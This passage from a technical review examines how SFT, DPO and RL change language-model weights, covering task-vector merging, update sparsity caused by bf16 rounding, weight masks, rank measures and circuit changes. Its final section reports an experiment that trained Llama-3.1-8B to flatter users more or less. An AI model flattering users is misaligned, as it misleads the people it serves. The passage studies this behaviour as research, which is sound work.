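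Several kinds of pretraining produce some disentanglement. Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024), in *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, found it in image models trained with labels, without labels, and with captions, and it was strongest in CLIP. They first trained a separate classifier for each task on top of the frozen base model. Adding the task vectors then improved accuracy by only two or three percentage points in most models. For DINO, the best λ was zero, so no updates were added, yet the model kept 90.9% of the fine-tuned accuracy. A high score after addition can therefore come almost entirely from the base model's features.

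### Where the separation comes from

Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, show that linearity alone doesn't ensure that a task vector changes the model's output only on its own task's inputs. τ · ∇f must also be zero on the other tasks' inputs. They get closer to this by training only the weights to which the base model's output is least sensitive. These are largely the same weights whichever task they use to find them, and deleting the least sensitive 10% barely affects the base model's accuracy on any of the tasks.

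This fits somewhat poorly with the reweighting account, because the method beat earlier ones at both addition and negation while changing weights that the base model hardly relies on. Fine-tuning may be using those weights as spare capacity. They could also be unused connections to features that the model already computes, in which case fine-tuning would give existing features a new route to the output.

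Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, propose a cause that fits reuse better. They prove that, under the linear approximation, disentanglement follows if the base model relies on separate internal features for separate tasks. Weight-matrix columns that belong to different tasks should then also be orthogonal. In CLIP, the angles between columns cluster around 90 degrees, but the angles between random columns would too. Liu and colleagues concede that different tasks often share features, so this separation rarely holds in practice.

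They therefore add a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each update towards orthogonality. In ViT-L/14, this raised accuracy after adding eight vectors from 84.1% to 88.2%, about the same accuracy as the models fine-tuned separately with the penalty. Those separate models therefore scored only about 88%, compared with about 94% without the penalty. The penalty also limits the size of the updates, so some of the improvement may come from changing the model less.

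### Merging current language models

Most of this evidence comes from image models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested addition on four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights. For each model, the study merged random subsets of 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions and measured average accuracy on 16 benchmarks.

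Task arithmetic was the only one of six methods that reliably helped, and the gain was small. Only 49% of two-model merges beat the base model, but all merges of six or more did, and merging all 12 gained about one percentage point on average. The individual fine-tuned versions were on average 1.1 points worse than the base model, so merging may work largely by averaging out the damage from each fine-tuning. Hitit and colleagues likewise attribute task arithmetic's success to averaging that stays close to the base model.

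Their results also count against orthogonality as the main explanation. One method, TSV-Merge, makes the main directions of the updates orthogonal before combining them, and with 12 models it scored 2.4 points below the base model. But it also moved the weights much further than task arithmetic did, which could explain the lower score.

Merging can fail badly on particular tasks. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on eight language tasks and merged the resulting models with task arithmetic. Accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell only from 96.0% to 94.4%. On QQP, the question-matching task, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 63.2%, about the score for always answering "different". On WNLI, a two-choice test of what pronouns refer to, it fell from 78.9% to 22.5%.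 Other merging methods mostly did poorly on the same tasks.

Cao and colleagues then merged all 28 pairs of the eight fine-tuned versions of a smaller Qwen model to see what predicts the losses. Neither the cosine similarity of the task vectors nor three other measures of conflict between updates significantly predicted them. The distance between the two models' last-layer activations on the same inputs predicted them for four of the five merging methods. With only 28 pairs, the study could have missed a weak effect of weight geometry, but activation distance was clearly the better predictor.

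These failures could occur whether the mechanisms are old or new. Two updates can interfere with each other because they adjust one old mechanism in opposite directions, or because they build new mechanisms in the same part of the model. Subtracting updates is a better way to distinguish these explanations, but these two studies of current language models tested only merging.

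## Are unrestricted updates small and sparse, and do mechanisms then stay the same?

When training can change every weight, the size and shape of the update result from learning rather than from limits the experimenter chose, so they could be better evidence of what the model had to learn. Sparsity has attracted the most attention because RL seems to leave most of a model's weights exactly as they were.

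### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared ten released models with their versions before RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, whereas SFT left only 6–15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps. Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights, and the updates had over 99% of the maximum rank. Mukherjee and colleagues count direct preference optimisation (DPO) as RL, although it trains on a fixed set of better and worse answers instead of answers the model generates as it learns.

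They then repeated one RL run, training only the weights that had changed the first time. The new model scored 72.2% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the model from the original run. This result would fit reweighting well if RL were adjusting a small part of the model's existing mechanisms and leaving the rest unchanged.

But much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about eight significant binary digits of each number. If an update is smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's value, the weight rounds back to its old value.

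*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) shows how strongly this affects RL. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves each weight by about the learning rate at every step (around 0.000003 in their runs). A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes, so it needs about 26 steps in the same direction. About 99% of all weights have a non-zero gradient at each step, so the unchanged weights are still receiving a training signal.

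Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes can add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used such a copy to count the changes in an RL run on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights.

| Number format | Weights that change per step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.5% |
| fp16 (16-bit, finer than bf16) | 2.4% |
| bf16 | 0.6% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

The same kind of update is thus almost completely dense or almost completely sparse, depending on the format.

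Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, remeasured sparsity with a test designed for bf16. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated two values as equal if they differed by less than 0.00001, which can miss real changes in very small weights. Under the new test, 36–92% of weights were unchanged after RL and 0.6–19% after SFT. The RL and SFT models were mostly different, so the two ranges are not directly comparable. The lowest RL figures came from a model with 1.5 billion weights that trained for more than 3,000 steps, while other RL runs from the same starting point left 46–54% unchanged. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity.

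SFT updates can look just as sparse as RL updates. In Altaf's first fine-tuning runs, which stored the weights in bf16 during training, 77–98% of the weights never changed, compared with at most 0.001% with 32-bit storage. Much of the contrast between RL and SFT is therefore probably due to learning rates, which developers keep low in RL because higher ones make training unstable.

Sparsity that comes from rounding is still real, because a model that runs in bf16 uses only its stored weights, so the changes that rounding removed cannot affect its answers. But this sparsity mainly shows that individual changes were small compared with the weights, and gives little reason to think that training selected a subnetwork.

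### Where the changes land

Zhu and colleagues argue that RL also tends to change the same weights from run to run. They compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the query matrix of a middle layer, an average of 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. The changes tended to fall outside what they call principal weights, the largest entries in an approximation of the matrix built from its leading directions. When they rotated a layer's weights without changing its function, the overlap between the weights that changed in that layer and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance.

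Rounding could produce all three patterns. Runs from the same base model start with the same large weights, and rounding hides the most changes in those weights. Principal weights tend to be large, and a rotation alters which weights are large.

Measuring how far the leading directions rotate is a test that doesn't depend on counting changed weights. In Qwen3-8B they hardly rotated under RL but rotated substantially under SFT. But this comparison is hard to interpret unless the updates are the same size, because Zhu and colleagues' own theory bounds the rotation by the norm of the update.

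If RL does avoid a matrix's strongest directions, that is evidence against the simplest kind of reweighting, in which training strengthens or weakens those directions. RL could still be amplifying faint features or making new connections between existing ones.

### Does it matter which weights train?

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, found that RL usually works when it trains only a random set of weights, which suggests that it doesn't need a particular subnetwork. They drew 20 random masks, each of which let RL change 1% of a Qwen2.5 model's weights and froze the rest. Training with nearly any of the masks matched or beat full training, although any two masks had almost no weights in common. Training as little as 0.05% of the weights still roughly matched full training, but performance collapsed when the share fell below about 0.01%.

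Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, found that the choice of weights matters a great deal. They ranked the weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by Fisher information,

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log π(y) / ∂θᵢ)²]

where π(y) is the probability the model gives to its own answer y, and the average runs over such answers. A weight has high Fisher information if a small change to it strongly affects those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues prove that a weight's expected gradient in RL can be no larger than √Fᵢ times the typical spread of the rewards. They then trained only the highest-ranked weights and compared the result with random masks of the same size. Before RL, the model scored 22.7% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and full training raised this to 56.4%.

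| Share of weights trained | Fisher mask | Random mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49.7% | 23.2% |
| 0.1% | 51.4% | 23.9% |
| 1% | 55.0% | 31.1% |
| 5% | 56.0% | 47.6% |

Differences in learning rates can explain most of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used the same rate, 0.0000005, for every run. Adewuyi and colleagues used 0.000001 when training all the weights, but raised it 100-fold when training 1% of them and 1,000-fold when training 0.1%.

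Adam moves every trained weight by about the learning rate η, so one step improves the objective by roughly η Σ|gᵢ|, where gᵢ is the gradient of weight i and the sum covers the trained weights. A random 1% of the weights contributes about 1% of the full sum, so equal progress requires a learning rate 100 times higher. Zhang and colleagues did not raise the learning rate to compensate when they trained with random masks. Their Fisher masks needed a smaller increase because they selected weights with large gradients. The top 1% of weights by Fisher information contained 47% of the top 1% by gradient size.

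So some weights give much more improvement per unit of movement, but other weights can also work if they move further. Neither study compared Fisher and random masks with the learning rate tuned separately for each, so neither shows whether any difference would remain. Random masks also made training collapse more often, and Adewuyi and colleagues tested these masks only on models with up to 1.5 billion weights.

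They argue that random masks work because only a few directions in weight space matter to RL at each step. They estimate that the gradients have an effective rank of about 44, but they used only 150 gradients, so the estimate could not have exceeded 150 even if the true rank were higher.

The 20 masks are a reason not to infer much about mechanisms from which weights an update changes. If nearly disjoint sets of weights can each produce the improvement, the weights that ordinary training changes are not necessarily where the skill resides.

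### Size and rank against noise

The size of an update varies greatly between stages of training. Altaf measured the update at each stage of OLMo 2 1B, whose developers published its intermediate versions. The SFT update had a relative size of 9.8%, while the later DPO and RL updates were each under 0.5%. Rounding strongly affects updates this small, and 39% of the entries in the DPO update and 52% in the RL update were exactly zero.

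Training settings alone can produce such differences. In Altaf's own experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the SFT update was 7.6 times as large as the DPO update, but SFT also took more than three times as many steps, at four times the learning rate.

Rank is no easier to interpret. Altaf found that measures of rank conflict in one SFT update, and the same conflict appears across thirteen pairs of released models. Counting all but the weakest directions gives 91–99% of full rank, but stable rank is 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. Real updates clearly have structure, but two control experiments suggest that this structure is weak evidence of what the model learned.

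One control was accidental. The SFT model turned out not to descend from the main published version of the OLMo base model, and the two don't share their initial random weights. The difference between them still had a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, almost the same as the 8.0% of the real SFT update.

Altaf also ran a deliberate control, training one model with DPO on real preferences and another on the same pairs after swapping the better and worse answers in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model preferred the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, about chance. Yet the updates had the same size and nearly the same stable rank, and their strongest directions overlapped about as much as those of two runs on real preferences. It was therefore impossible to tell from these measurements which model had learned the preferences.

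They also don't show how much an update affects behaviour. Wu and colleagues based their argument on the effective rank of the weights, which hardly changes under any update of this size. In seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, neither the real update nor random noise of the same size changed it by more than 0.5%.

One of the random updates that wrecked Qwen3-0.6B in Altaf's experiment had exactly the same singular values as the real update. Singular values determine an update's norm and every measure of its rank, so the two updates matched on all of these and differed only in their directions. The measurements researchers usually report therefore leave out the directions, which determine the update's effect.

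### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

Tracing circuits avoids these problems, but so far it covers only a few behaviours. Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking, such as working out which object is in which box after reading a description. Llama-7B and versions of it fine-tuned on other tasks, including arithmetic, used largely the same circuit. The base model's circuit, run alone inside the fine-tuned models, did better than the whole base model. Most of the improvement came from better handling of information about the correct entity's position. This is reweighting in a strong sense, since the same components carry out the same procedure with better results.

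*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used mathematical tasks chosen because fine-tuning brings large gains on them, and reached a different result. The circuits' nodes (components such as attention heads) stayed largely the same after fine-tuning, but their edges (the connections between nodes) changed substantially, mostly in the middle layers. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. Base models already handled entity tracking fairly well, so they had a working circuit that fine-tuning could improve.

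Low-rank updates can contribute to this rewiring. Wang, Hu and colleagues designed a version of LoRA that gives a higher rank to layers where more edges change, and it beat standard LoRA by 2.46% on average with a similar number of trained values. This suggests that low-rank updates help most in layers where edges are changing, which is a reason not to treat low rank as a sign that the circuit stays the same.

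However, an edge can appear in a circuit because training strengthened an existing connection. To compare circuits, Wang, Hu and colleagues scored each edge by its estimated effect on the model's predictions and kept those above the 95th percentile. In the toy network from the first section, update A raises the weight on h2 from 0.1 to 1.5. A circuit diagram with a threshold of 0.5 would show this as a new edge, although the update only reweights an existing detector.

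The methods for finding circuits are also unstable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports 330 circuits for the same task in the same GPT-2 small model, found by varying only the search settings. Of 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Results should vary less when the settings are fixed, but measuring edge changes still requires a baseline from repeated searches of an unchanged model, just as measuring rank requires a noise baseline.

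### Rewriting and reweighting a behaviour

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang and colleagues compared SFT with DPO by looking at a model's internal activity. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of two behaviours, repeating itself and flattering the user. They picked out the 26 units whose activity best predicted repetition and the 92 that best predicted flattery. They then found the main directions along which each set of units varied together when the behaviour occurred.

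Wang and colleagues measured how far training moved these directions by averaging the squared cosines of the angles between the old set and the new one. This overlap is 1 if both sets span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.939 after DPO and 0.745 after SFT. Running DPO after SFT did not restore the original directions. They conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry behind a behaviour, whereas training on rewards mostly reweights it.

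The controlled experiments used only DPO for reward training, so they don't show what happens when a model learns from its own answers. The main directions can also change without a new mechanism if old features start to occur together more often.

The behavioural results also make SFT and DPO hard to compare. On Wang and colleagues' two flattery scores, the SFT run meant to increase flattery ended at 0.886 and 0.646, and the one meant to reduce it ended at 0.442 and 0.330. The corresponding DPO runs ended close together, at 0.370 and 0.474 for the increase and 0.342 and 0.436 for the reduction. DPO's two runs on repetition also ended near each other. If DPO hardly moved the behaviour in either direction, we should expect little change in the geometry behind it. A fair comparison would need SFT and DPO runs that changed the behaviour by the same amount.
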